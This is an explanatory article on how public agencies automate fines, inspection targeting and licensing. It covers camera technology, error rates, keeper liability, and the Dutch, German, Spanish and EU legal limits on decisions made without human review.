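# Automated enforcement, inspection targeting and licensing decisions by public agencies

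## What is automated in a fine, an inspection and a licence

Public agencies use cameras, sensors and software to detect and penalise breaches of a rule, a practice called automated enforcement. The best-known example is the speed camera. Agencies use similar software to choose which restaurants, factories or shipments to inspect, and to handle applications for permits, visas and other licences. These uses developed in different offices and under different laws, but all involve administrative decisions, in which an authority applies a general rule to one person or business. Imposing a fine and granting or refusing a licence are decisions of this kind, and an inspection helps the authority find out whether to make one.

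Snow (2017) distinguished four meanings of "automated" in *Automated Road Traffic Enforcement*, a review of British practice for the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. A procedure may run automatically from offence to penalty without a court hearing, even if clerks do all the work on paper. A device such as a breathalyser may supply the proof while a police officer stays in charge. A system may be automatic throughout, from photograph to letter. Or a device may prevent the offence, as when an ignition lock stops a drunk driver from starting the car. When judging a particular system, it is more useful to ask which steps software performs than whether the system is automated.

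### The steps of a decision

Most cases have five steps. The authority detects a possible breach or receives an application, identifies the person concerned, decides, notifies that person of the result, and hears any objection.

A 2015 survey reproduced in the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* lists New York City's speed-camera fine as a flat $50 for driving at least 10 miles an hour over the limit. A roadside device measures the speed and photographs the vehicle, so nobody has to be there to detect the offence. Number-plate recognition software then reads the plate from the image so that a computer can check it against a database and find a name and address. Deciding whether to issue a fine means confirming that only one vehicle was in the detection zone, that the plate is legible, that the recorded speed exceeds the threshold,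 and that the law permitted a camera at that place and hour. Software can make most of these checks and print the letter. Some countries have automated the whole process of issuing the fine, according to FHWA, but American law may require an agency to review the evidence first. A person usually considers any objections.

Identification is the difficult step because a number plate identifies the car, not its driver. Many legislatures have addressed this through registered-keeper liability, which makes the person in whose name the vehicle is registered liable for the fine, whoever was driving. Where the driver is liable instead, staff need a usable picture of the driver's face and must match it to a person. In some American jurisdictions, staff reportedly threw out up to 20 per cent of recorded violations because the driver in the picture and the registered owner were of different sexes, and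 glare on the windscreen made other pictures unusable. In Britain, the keeper need not pay for another driver's speeding offence but must tell the police who was driving.

Under registered-keeper liability, the owner of a car that a whole family drives pays for everyone's speeding, and FHWA notes that people who share cars are more likely to have low incomes. Fines on owners also tend to come without points on a driving licence, so a rich driver can pay and keep speeding.

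In a restaurant inspection, by contrast, a human inspector detects violations by looking at the kitchen and its fridges. Software comes in earlier, to help choose which kitchen to visit. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* describes a British tool for this purpose. Its developers trained a model on past hygiene ratings, the 2011 census and commercial map data to predict the rating of a business awaiting its first inspection. A council that ranks businesses by such a prediction is using a risk score, a number that ranks premises, shipments or applicants by the predicted chance of a violation. People handle everything after the ranking, from the visit to the appeal. The agency built the tool as a proof of concept and decided against live use, as the Food Standards Agency's *FSA developing an AI based proof of concept that prioritises businesses* records.

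The usual measure of inspections is the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation. If inspectors visit 200 restaurants and find violations in 50, the hit rate is 25 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret because inspection records show the true outcome only for the restaurants someone chose to inspect. Statisticians call such records selective labels. An agency that trains its next model on them may create a feedback loop, in which the previous model's selections affect the new model's training data.

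An agency deciding on a building permit has nothing to detect, and the applicant supplies the name. Software can check that the form is complete. If the architect submits the design as a digital model, software can also measure the building's height, its distance from the boundary or the width of an escape route, and compare each with the limit in the building code. Software is much less useful for deciding whether the building suits its street, or whether a neighbour's loss of light matters more than the applicant's wish for another storey. In *Germany*, a survey of German administrative law, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report that legal scholars there rule out full automation for acts that require a balancing of interests, and for acts on which third parties or other authorities must have a say. A permit for a large building will often involve both.

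### Who decides

Software and officials divide the five steps in three common ways. In the first, software detects and a person decides. The Australian state of Queensland uses this arrangement for its mobile-phone and seatbelt cameras. Image-recognition software checks each photograph for a phone in the hand or a missing belt. An employee of the private company that runs the cameras looks at every picture the software flags and passes on the plausible ones. Two officials at the state revenue office then decide whether to issue a fine. This is individual review, in which a person looks at the evidence in a particular case before the decision goes out.

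In the second arrangement, software chooses which places a person will inspect, as in the restaurant case. The software's output is not evidence of a violation. If a restaurant with a high risk score turns out to be spotless, its owner loses an hour or two to the visit, whereas a driver who is wrongly fined has to pay or contest the fine. An agency can therefore accept a selection tool that is wrong most of the time, as long as it does better than the method it replaced.

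Finally, software may decide alone. A fully automated decision is one with legal effect that an authority issues without individual review. The distinction between automated and reviewed decisions is not always clear, because a reviewer who approves everything adds little scrutiny. Reviewers who face thousands of similar pictures are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system proposes without checking it properly.

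### Two ways of counting errors

People often quote a single error rate for a system of this kind, but two rates with similar names can differ greatly. The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the system wrongly flags, while the false discovery rate is the share of issued fines or flags that are wrong.

Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the 2024 counts for the phone and seatbelt cameras. The software made 208.4 million assessments and flagged 2.7 million of them. The company's reviewers sent 137,000 on to the revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines. In the table below, every fine counts as a real offence, every flag that led to no fine counts as a mistake, and the software is assumed to have missed no offences.

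| | Offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 114,000 | 2,586,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Software did not flag it | 0 | 205,700,000 | 205,700,000 |
| Total | 114,000 | 208,286,000 | 208,400,000 |

The software wrongly flagged 2,586,000 of the 208,286,000 compliant cases that year, a false positive rate of about 1.2 per cent. Those errors made up about 96 per cent of its 2,700,000 flags, which is the false discovery rate.

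The gap arises because offences are rare. Only about one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine, so even a small error rate among compliant cases produces far more false flags than correct ones. To bring the false discovery rate down to 10 per cent without missing an offender, the software could wrongly flag only about six in every 100,000 compliant cases, roughly 1/200 of its actual rate.

The software still works as a filter, and it spared the reviewers 98.7 per cent of the assessments. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of human checks is useful while the software's accuracy improves. The assumptions behind the table push the error rates up, since a reviewer may reject a real offence because the picture is poor. But the figures show what would happen if the state posted a fine for every flag.

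They do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. To estimate that, one would need the number of fines that the revenue office or a court later cancelled, and even this would miss the wrong fines that people paid because objecting was too much trouble. The calculation is easier for an inspection programme, because the hit rate and the false discovery rate of the selections add up to 100 per cent if inspectors find every violation in the cases they inspect.

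### Why software decides alone mostly under simple rules

Software can issue a decision by itself only if the rule can be written as a test on data that the agency holds. For example, after Parliament abolished Britain's speed limits in 1930, the police had to prove that a motorist had driven badly. This was a matter of opinion, which a device that measures speed could not have settled. Parliament brought limits back in 1934, and from then on, as Snow points out, the police could prove the offence by showing that a car had exceeded the limit.

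A computer must also be able to work out the penalty. New York charges a flat $50, so there is nothing left to decide once the speed is known. A scale also works. In the same survey, Portland, Oregon, charged between $110 and $1,150 depending on the place and the speed, which a computer can look up. Automation is harder when the amount depends on how blameworthy the driver was or what the driver can afford. The Dutch traffic-fines act avoids this problem by applying a standard tariff whatever the circumstances (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025, *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*).

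German law makes this practical limit a legal one. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met, and the courts review that judgment only in part. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found few practical examples so far, chiefly the notices charging households for public broadcasting and the registration of motor vehicles. Vehicle registration is about as close as German practice comes to software granting a licence.

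These conditions still leave some cases unclear. A rule may give the authority no discretion but depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which no program can measure. An authority may also have discretion in general but only one lawful option in a particular case, and some scholars would let software decide such cases. Bavaria dropped the ban on automating discretionary decisions in its own digital act of 2022. The act instead requires regular checks of the algorithms, and officials must offer advice and hearings by non-digital means. The limit is therefore partly a political choice, but a state that relaxes it still has to find a way to express the judgement in code.

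Authorities can also split the work by case. German tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless a risk-management system finds an anomaly, a random check selects the return, or the taxpayer uses a field on the form to ask for an official to handle it. This is a form of triage, the sorting of applications into groups that receive different amounts of scrutiny.

A fixed rule is crude. A camera treats people the same regardless of colour, religion or sex, as Snow observes, but it also cannot allow for circumstances, so a parent rushing a sick child to hospital gets the same letter as everyone else. In such cases, automation postpones judgement until the objection stage, so it reaches only the people who object.

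### How mass enforcement became possible

Britain simplified the procedure for issuing fines before it introduced speed cameras. Its courts first accepted a constable's watch as proof of speeding in 1906. In 1960 Parliament created the fixed penalty notice, a set fine that spares both sides a court hearing. It covered two offences, inadequate lights at night and unpaid parking meters. The police issued 16,921 notices that year and more than a million a year by 1970. Drivers ignored about a third of the 23 million notices issued up to 1974, and the authorities often could not prove who had parked the car, so a 1974 act made the owner liable. Camera evidence of speeding became admissible under the Road Traffic Act 1991. The early cameras used film. A small one held 30 metres of it and printed its readings on each frame, according to Commercial Motor's *Smile, you're on Candid Camera*. Someone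 had to collect and develop the roll, which limited how many drivers a camera could catch, according to Auto Express' *UK speed cameras explained*.

Digital images and mobile data links removed that limit, and a computerised vehicle register let software match a plate to a keeper at once and draft the letter. Average-speed cameras, which time a car between two points, fell in price from £1.5 million per mile of road in 2000 to about £100,000 in 2016. Cameras accounted for 52 per cent of police fixed penalties in 2011 and 74 per cent in 2015, though Snow thinks cuts to police budgets may have been the main cause of the rise. By then British drivers were receiving up to 12 million penalties a year. Only about a million of them were for speeding and red lights, according to the RAC Foundation's *Automated road traffic enforcement* (2017). Local authorities issued most of the rest, 8 million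 for parking and 2.5 million for bus lanes, box junctions and the like.

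## The legal basis for penalties without human review

A camera or a register check can lead to a valid fine only if a statute allows it. Someone advising an agency has to settle, roughly in this order, what kind of penalty it is, whether the vehicle's keeper may have to pay for what the driver did, whether software may take the decision alone, and what the notice and the appeal must offer. All four questions have arisen under the Dutch traffic-fines act of 1990 (Wahv), which authorities use to issue nearly eight million fines a year. The evaluation by de Wilde and Nauta was the first to cover the whole act.

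### Criminal, administrative or civil

Before 1990 the Dutch police and prosecutors handled minor traffic offences under criminal law. They offered drivers a settlement, but many ignored it, and each of these cases then took up the time of police, prosecutors and judges. Under the Wahv, the authority now imposes a fine, which the recipient must pay unless he or she appeals. The officer has to establish only that the offence happened, whereas a criminal court would also ask whether the driver was to blame.

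This simplified procedure is for minor offences. The committee that advises on the act's scope accepts an offence only if it is ethically neutral, can be proved objectively and has caused no injury or damage. The maximum fine in 2025 was €515. Legislators have moved some offences back to criminal law so that repeat offenders face heavier penalties.

A traffic fine is a "criminal charge" under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, even if national law calls it administrative, so the presumption of innocence applies. A Dutch appeal court concluded in 2013 that a driver questioned by an officer may stay silent, and that the officer must say so, although the Wahv contains no such rule. De Wilde and Nauta want Parliament to write it into law. A European agency that uses administrative fines therefore gets a simpler procedure, but the people it fines keep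 the main rights of a defendant.

American legislatures that permit enforcement cameras mostly impose a civil penalty on the vehicle's owner, much like a parking ticket. A civil case has a lower standard of proof than a criminal one. Sweden instead still holds the driver criminally liable for speeding.

### Fining the keeper for the driver's act

Article 5 of the Wahv makes the registered keeper liable where the police have not identified the driver on the spot. The original text covered cases in which they "cannot" do so at once. Parliament changed this to "have not" in 1997, apparently to let officers fine more keepers. The courts still require an officer who had a real chance to stop the car to fine the driver. A judge may assume that there was no such chance until the keeper disputes it, and must then rule on the point, if necessary after asking the officer to explain. Heavy traffic is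 a good enough reason for not stopping a car, and so is being on a bicycle.

The argument is of little use against an unattended camera, but it matters for handheld laser guns. These usually take no picture, and the prosecution service instructs officers to stop the driver or explain in writing why they fined the keeper instead.

Article 8 obliges the prosecutor to cancel a keeper's fine if someone used the vehicle against the keeper's will and the keeper could not reasonably have prevented it, if a business had rented it out for three months or less under a written contract that identifies the renter, or if the keeper had already disposed of it. A signed confession from the actual driver is not enough. The courts apply the list strictly. An owner who had rented out his car through SnappCar, a platform for sharing private cars, could not rely on the rental exception because he was not renting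 it out as a business. Parliament had limited the exception to businesses after one keeper repeatedly produced rental contracts with a nonexistent customer abroad.

A prosecutor who cancels the keeper's fine may fine the driver instead, normally within eight months of the offence. Staff at the CJIB, the Dutch fine-collection agency, believe enforcement is so efficient because keepers are strictly liable. De Wilde and Nauta would extend this liability by abolishing the rental exception, since rental companies already charge fines to their customers.

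In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the presumption of innocence allows the state to fine a person who can show that somebody else was driving. A driver had failed to give way to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, and the fine went to Mr Falk, the car's keeper. He argued that he had lent the car to an acquaintance. They had since fallen out, so he had no practical way of getting the money back. Lending a car is not one of the situations in Article 8, and the Dutch courts made him pay.

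The Strasbourg court accepted this. It reasoned that the presumption of innocence is not absolute, and that a state may use presumptions of fact or law if it keeps them within reasonable limits, considers what is at stake for the person and respects the rights of the defence. The judges considered both road safety, which suffers if offences caught by a device go unpunished, and Mr Falk's opportunity to argue on appeal that an exception applied or that the police could have stopped the car. De Wilde and Nauta find it striking that the court seems to accept the fine even where the keeper can prove that someone else had the vehicle. But because the reasoning depends on proportionality, it supports a modest fine with a working appeal much more strongly than it would support a driving ban for a keeper who was not driving.

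Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in ruling C-038 of 2020. It struck down a provision that made the owner jointly liable with the driver for offences caught on camera, because the authorities could punish an owner without showing that the owner had committed the offence or was at fault. The authorities could keep using the cameras, but they had to link the offence to a person. Both courts applied a presumption of innocence, so an agency cannot assume that courts in one country will uphold keeper liability because courts in another have done so.

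### Whether software may decide alone

Dutch courts first dealt with fully automated fines in cases about vehicle insurance and roadworthiness tests, where no camera is involved. Each day the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, compares its register of vehicles with the registers of insurance policies and roadworthiness tests. If a vehicle appears to be uninsured, the keeper receives a letter and has six weeks to show that it was covered and that, for instance, the insurer entered it incorrectly. Otherwise a fine normally follows. For a missed roadworthiness test, the keeper is fined straight away, without a letter first.

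In July 2015 the appeal court at Arnhem-Leeuwarden held that no competent officer had imposed such a fine. It considered the process fully automated, with a penalty in every case, and thought the RDW had not done enough to rule out special circumstances that needed a closer look. The Supreme Court overruled it in February 2016, in a type of proceeding that settles a point of law for future cases. It held, based on the text and purpose of the Wahv, that the power to fine does not depend on someone first checking for special circumstances.

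According to de Wilde and Nauta, the computer produces the data and an RDW officer still decides whether to impose each fine, so that ruling does not approve fines decided by software. The appeal court had reason to worry. The duty to insure continues for as long as the vehicle is on the register, so keepers who had scrapped a car or dismantled a moped without telling the RDW were fined again every three months. Surcharges turned these fines into large debts, and some people were jailed for not paying. The RDW now imposes insurance fines twice a year and writes to or calls people whose fines are piling up.

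A register can also be wrong because of fraud. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), strangers had used Mr Romet's stolen driving licence to register vehicles in his name, and he received the fines. The European Court of Human Rights held that a fine after a register check is compatible with the presumption of innocence, provided the person has had an opportunity to contest it. But the court found a breach of his right to private life, because the authorities had not cancelled the licence promptly after he reported it missing.

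Data protection law adds a more general limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. National law may make exceptions if it contains suitable safeguards. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion the Dutch data protection authority wrote for the finance ministry, states that the article clearly covers fully automated fines, tax assessments and permits, because each changes a person's legal position.

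The Dutch legislature has lifted the ban for public bodies, except for decisions based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. Under the opinion's test, software that selects everyone who declares more than a certain amount is profiling if it does so because large amounts tend to go with errors. It is not profiling if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies above that amount, because the software is then only applying the law to a known fact. By this test, a speed camera that compares a measured speed of 62 with a limit of 50 does not profile anyone, but a risk score for a taxpayer is profiling.

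The authority considers the exemption flawed because it leaves the safeguards to each agency, although the GDPR requires them to be in legislation. An agency must therefore rely on safeguards in another statute. The general administrative law act will often be sufficient, but the agency has to check this for every process, and vulnerable groups may need additional safeguards.

Criminal enforcement falls under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of the directive similarly bans solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention, so a police force gains little by arguing that the GDPR does not apply to it.

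The EU court's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 makes it difficult for an agency to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an official sign what the computer proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and passes the score to banks. In this case a bank refused the loan, but the court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depended heavily on it. By the same logic, a risk score that officials nearly always follow may count as the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accordingly requires meaningful human intervention after the software's choice and before its consequences. The official must understand how the selection works and be able to judge whether it was right in each case. CJIB officers examine each camera picture before a Dutch speeding fine goes out, so the fine involves a human decision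 at the right point if they examine the picture properly.

Choosing someone for an inspection does not change their legal position, and according to the opinion, the time and trouble of an ordinary check are not a significant effect. The effect can become significant if checks are repeated, or if an agency stores the flag or shares it with other agencies without a person having looked at the case. The authority wants specific legislation for such storage or sharing.

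The hardest case in the opinion is a tax return that the computer scores as low risk and then assesses without human involvement. The authority allows this, reasoning that the score only determines who gets a manual check, while the amount of tax is a separate decision based on the return, not on profiling. This is a fine distinction, because without the low score an official would have looked at the return. It is most convincing where the computer accepts what the taxpayer declared, since the taxpayer then has little to complain about.

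Practice has lagged behind these conditions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) describes the tax service's own report on its selection tools. The service had more than 100 in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Nearly 15 per cent involved no human intervention, which may be lawful if the selection has no significant consequences. Documentation was a bigger problem. For 40 per cent of the tools, the selection criteria rested on general experience, which the authority does not accept as a justification, and for almost 15 per cent nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. The service had carried out a data protection impact assessment, which should have tested these points, for fewer than 10 per cent of the tools. The authority asked for a plan to fix this by December 2025.

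### How national rules differ

Germany's section 35a, which bars full automation where an official has discretion, is among the stricter rules. Among the loosest is section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, which simply lists automated decision-making as one of the ways an authority may decide, alongside decisions by one official or several.

Finland's 2023 amendments to its administrative procedure act fall in between. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it requires individual assessment, or if an official has already assessed the part that does. A private individual must also be able to request a correction free of charge, and a person must handle the request.

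China regulates the evidence used to impose a penalty. Under Article 41 of its Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, an agency must put monitoring equipment through a legal and technical review before using it, put up visible signs, and publish the equipment's locations. The agency must then check each record, and it cannot base a penalty on one that is unchecked, unclear or incomplete. The Chinese rule is less explicit than the German one about which decisions software may make, but an agency would find it hard to issue a camera fine without any review.

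### Spain's automated labour sanctions

Spain's legislation goes furthest. Its labour inspectorate enforces the rules on employment contracts, working hours and social security contributions, and two measures adopted in 2021 allow software to open a case against an employer and propose the fine. *Decisiones administrativas automatizadas en materia social* (Goerlich Peset, 2021) explains that the first, a decree-law in January, gave the inspectorate direct access to social security data and amended the law on labour offences to cover computer-generated infringement reports. The second, Royal Decree 688/2021 in August, added the procedure, which took effect on 1 January 2022 according to *Jurisdicción Social* (2021), the journal of the Spanish judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia.

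In the labour procedure, software compares data the state already holds and issues a report charging the employer with an infringement. The employer may object. If the objection raises facts or circumstances that differ from those in the report, the automated procedure stops and an official takes over the case. An employer who does not object may never deal with a person.

In *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo*, Díaz Rodríguez (2026), a professor of labour law, considers the scheme unusable as it stands. One of his objections is to the decree's wording, which requires the report to set out the "facts verified". Spanish law presumes that facts verified by an inspector are true, but the decree leaves open whether this presumption also covers facts that software has inferred by comparing database entries, without visiting a workplace or questioning anyone.

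His other, more fundamental objection concerns fault. Spanish law allows an administrative penalty only for someone who acted intentionally or negligently. An inspector can at least consider whether an employer was at fault, though inspectors seldom spend long on this when the facts look plain. When a program only compares data, fault is presumed from the start and the employer has to disprove it. The handover to an official softens this by letting the employer raise an excuse, but only after the accusation. The Wahv avoids the problem because a Dutch officer need not consider blame at all.

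Díaz Rodríguez suggests that Spain could do something similar for a few offences, such as employing a worker who has not been registered with social security. An employer can register someone online at any hour, so the legislature could declare that no mishap excuses the omission, and a simple program could then apply the rule. *Obligations subject to automatized administrative monitoring*, another study from Spain, similarly argues that a legislature that intends software to check an obligation should build the safeguards into the rule that creates it.

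There are no figures on use because the inspectorate has never switched the system on, and Díaz Rodríguez thinks it is unlikely to. The inspectorate's ordinary work suggests the scale at which such a system might operate. Inspección de Trabajo y Seguridad Social's *Informe Anual ITSS 2024* counts 130,416 infringements in 2024, with proposed fines of €541 million.

The inspectorate also uses its data in a way that needs no automated penalty. It writes to companies whose records suggest irregular contracts, asks them to correct the problem, and inspects those that do not. In 2024 companies converted 50,530 temporary contracts into permanent ones under this campaign, compared with 27,257 after ordinary inspections, though some of those conversions might have happened anyway. The inspectorate accuses nobody in these letters, so the question of fault does not arise until an inspector takes up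 the case. Spain's social security treasury has used fully automated procedures for debt claims since 2023 and for some registrations of workers since 2025. In these procedures it is collecting money owed or updating a register, and does not have to prove anyone's guilt.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies in addition to these rules, but only to some of the systems. It does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a radar camera that sets fines from a table falls outside it. Software that has learned to recognise a phone in a driver's hand counts as AI under the act, but that alone does not make it high-risk.

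For public agencies, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on a list of uses in the act's Annex III. The list includes systems that help examine applications for visas, residence permits and asylum, and systems that assess the risk posed by a person entering the EU. It also includes several police uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence or predicting whether a person will offend. Restaurant inspections, building permits and ordinary traffic cameras are not listed by name, but a police camera system could still come under one of the law-enforcement items, depending on what the software does with the evidence. The act's preamble excludes the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement category.

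High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need a safety assessment, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, most of the obligations on an agency that uses software to sort visa applications come from the GDPR and national law.

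### What the notice and the appeal must offer

*Falk* and *Romet* both depended on the chance to object, so a weak notice or appeal can undermine the whole scheme. A Dutch notice must briefly describe the offence and give its time, place and official code, along with the amount due, the payment date and a case number. It must also include a warning that the amount will rise if the recipient pays late. Keepers learn from the notice that they can appeal and name the actual driver.

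The authority must send the notice within four months of learning the keeper's name and address, and may not impose a fine more than five years after the offence. If the letter comes back, the authority tries the address in the population register if that is different. If the second letter comes back too, the law treats the keeper as informed. This rule is harsh in combination with the surcharges, which raise the fine by 50 per cent after the first reminder and double the increased amount after the second. A fine of €100 thus becomes €300 for someone who may never have seen the notice.

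The notice comes without evidence. Recipients can view a camera picture and the cameras' inspection reports on the CJIB's website. To see other evidence, such as an officer's statement, they generally have to appeal first. One representative told de Wilde and Nauta that he often files an appeal without arguments, just to obtain the file, and adds the arguments later. Sending the evidence earlier might prevent some appeals, but not every enforcement body can do this.

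An appeal goes first to the public prosecutor, then to a local judge and finally to the appeal court at Arnhem-Leeuwarden. There is no court fee, but appellants must deposit security before the local judge will hear the case, which is a real obstacle for those appealing because they cannot afford the fine. Judges may reduce the fine because of special circumstances, including personal ones, or because the case took too long or the prosecutor failed to hear the appellant.

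## Detecting offences with roadside cameras

Speed and red-light cameras record physical quantities, such as a time or a position. Newer cameras that detect phone use and seatbelt offences take a picture, and software classifies what it shows. This difference affects how an agency can test a camera and what a person has to check afterwards.

### Measuring speed

Most speed radars use the Doppler effect. They send out radio waves of a known frequency, and the waves that bounce off an approaching car return at a slightly higher one. The shift is 2*vf*/*c*, where *v* is the car's speed, *f* the transmitted frequency and *c* the speed of light. A car driving straight towards a 24-gigahertz radar at 100 km/h shifts the signal by about 4,450 hertz.

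A roadside unit points across the road at an angle, so it measures only part of the car's motion and has to divide its reading by the cosine of the angle. At 20 degrees, the uncorrected reading is 94 per cent of the true speed. If the installer sets the unit one degree off that angle, the result is wrong by about 0.6 per cent. The beam is also fairly wide, so a second car in the detection zone can spoil the evidence.

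A laser device calculates a car's speed from the change in its distance. It sends out short pulses of infrared light for perhaps a third of a second and times how long each takes to return, which is about 0.67 microseconds for a car 100 metres away. The beam is narrow enough to pick out one car in traffic, but it can slide along the bodywork during the measurement. If it moves from the windscreen of an approaching car to a point a metre further forward, the reading goes up by about 11 km/h, so the software has to reject any series of distances that does not fit a steady speed.

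Road loops are coils of wire under the surface that react to the metal of a passing vehicle. The time a car takes to travel between two loops gives its speed. If the loops are 2 metres apart, the car takes 144 milliseconds at 50 km/h and 120 at 60 km/h. The calculation is simple, but workers have to cut into the road to install or repair the coils. Manufacturers now offer radar units that avoid this. Salivio (2026), in *Verra Mobility launches AI road safety cameras in Australia*, describes a fixed camera that hangs on an existing pole, detects red-light offences, measures spot and average speeds, and reads number plates.

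Average-speed control uses two cameras, one at each end of a stretch of road. Number-plate recognition matches the vehicle at both ends, and synchronised clocks give the time in between. Suppose the cameras are 3 kilometres apart, the limit is 100 km/h and a car takes 96 seconds:

3 km ÷ 96 s × 3,600 s/h = 112.5 km/h

The authority then subtracts a tolerance for measurement error. With a tolerance of 3 per cent, or 3.4 km/h, the result is 109.1 km/h. If the authority rounds down, the fine is for driving 9 km/h over the limit.

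Over this distance, a clock error of a tenth of a second changes the result by only about 0.1 km/h. The measured length of the road matters more, because a driver who cuts every bend travels a shorter distance. Surveyors can measure the shortest line a car could take, so any error favours the driver. A stop for petrol also lowers the average, and a car that averaged 112.5 km/h must have gone at least that fast at some point. Drivers can avoid detection by a single-spot camera if they brake as they approach it, but that does not work here. The drawback is that the system has to record the plate of every vehicle that enters the stretch, including the majority that are not speeding.

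### Catching a car at a red light

A red-light camera must record evidence that the light was red when a vehicle crossed the stop line. The camera is connected to the traffic signal, so it can register when the red phase begins, and a loop or radar at the line detects vehicles. If a vehicle crosses during red, often after a grace period of a fraction of a second, the camera takes one picture showing the vehicle at the line and the red light, and another a moment later, with the vehicle further into the junction. The second picture shows whether the vehicle kept going, which protects drivers who stopped slightly too late. The camera also records how long the light had been red.

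A red-light camera can work perfectly and still produce unfair fines if the amber phase is too short. A driver travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. A driver closer to the line than that when the light changes cannot stop in time, and needs up to *t* + *v*/2*a* seconds to reach the line without speeding up. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, this comes to 3.3 seconds. If the amber is shorter, some drivers who were within the speed limit cannot avoid crossing on red without speeding up. An assessment of a red-light programme therefore needs the signal timings as well as the camera's test certificate.

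### Choices in a programme

An agency that buys cameras has to decide where to put them, whether to move them, how much speeding to tolerate, and whether to start with warnings.

The Road Safety Commission of Western Australia (WA) chooses camera sites using crash and speed data and information from the police, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. South Australia also considers traffic volume and whether a site has infrastructure on which its phone cameras can be mounted, according to the South Australian Government's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

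Agencies can place cameras where crashes have happened, or spread them widely so that drivers expect them everywhere. New York City does some of both. State law allows its cameras only within a quarter of a mile of a school, but the city had more than 2,200 of them in 750 school zones by the end of 2023. *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report*, which the city's transportation department wrote for the state legislature, gives both crash history and general deterrence as reasons for the sites.

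The threshold for a fine is separate from the tolerance for measurement error and reflects a decision not to penalise minor speeding. New York's margin is 10 miles an hour, so a driver can do 35 without a fine on a street with the usual limit of 25. A generous threshold makes it hard for drivers to argue that the device was slightly off or that their attention lapsed for a second, but it also lets them drive at speeds the city considers dangerous without being fined. In 2023, 97.3 per cent of New York's violations were for 11 to 20 miles an hour over the limit. With so many offences near the bottom of the range, a lower threshold would probably produce far more fines.

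San Francisco began using speed cameras in 2025. According to Carscoops (2026), a first offender caught driving 11 to 15 miles an hour over the limit gets a warning, and anyone driving faster than that gets a ticket straight away.

Many programmes also begin with a period in which offenders receive only warnings. WA ran one for eight months in 2025 and detected more than 380,000 offences before the first fines on 8 October. When it added cameras on the Mitchell Freeway in Perth in June 2026, drivers there got another six months of caution notices for phone and seatbelt offences, while speeding fines began at once. Treating the offences differently makes sense if drivers know the speed limit but don't know that having a phone on the lap is illegal. A warning period also lets staff practise on real cases and provides a baseline for later comparisons. The drawback is that the agency doesn't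 penalise people for conduct it considers deadly.

A fixed camera suits a place that is always dangerous, but regular drivers soon learn where to brake. Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025* (2026) reports that the Dutch authorities argue movable cameras make enforcement less predictable and raise the chance of being caught. Security Management's *Meer flitspalen op komst* reports that the Dutch prosecution service planned to increase the number of permitted camera sites from about 650 to 1,450 in 2026, using both fixed and movable devices. In WA, the ten camera trailers rotate around four regions and do the same work as the fixed cameras. They are bright yellow, which suggests that the state wants drivers to see them.

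### Phones and seatbelts

A police officer at the roadside can easily miss a phone in a driver's lap. A camera on a trailer mast, gantry or bridge has a better view because it looks down on the road. Sussex Police, in southern England, use cameras that photograph each vehicle from two angles. The steep view looks down through the windscreen into the driver's lap, while the shallow one shows the face and chest better, where a phone at the ear or a missing belt would be visible. An infrared flash lights the inside of the car by day or night without dazzling the driver, because people cannot see infrared light.

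The pictures then go to an image classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples to tell a hand holding a phone from an empty hand. It gives each picture a confidence score, say between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and people check only the pictures that score above it.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between missing offenders and wasting reviewers' time. Researchers at the University of Adelaide watched moving traffic in 2021 and found 2.5 per cent of drivers using a phone illegally. Suppose 10,000 drivers pass a camera and, at that rate, 250 are holding a phone. The other figures in this table are invented.

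| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Phone users flagged | 240 | 180 |
| Phone users missed | 10 | 70 |
| Other drivers flagged | 500 | 40 |
| False discovery rate of the flags | 68% | 18% |

An agency that pays people to check every flag can use the low threshold, since the 500 innocent drivers flagged never hear about it. The high threshold would cut the pictures to review from 740 to 220, but it would miss 60 more phone users. Neither threshold would be acceptable if the software issued fines without human review, since even at the high threshold 18 per cent of them would be wrong.

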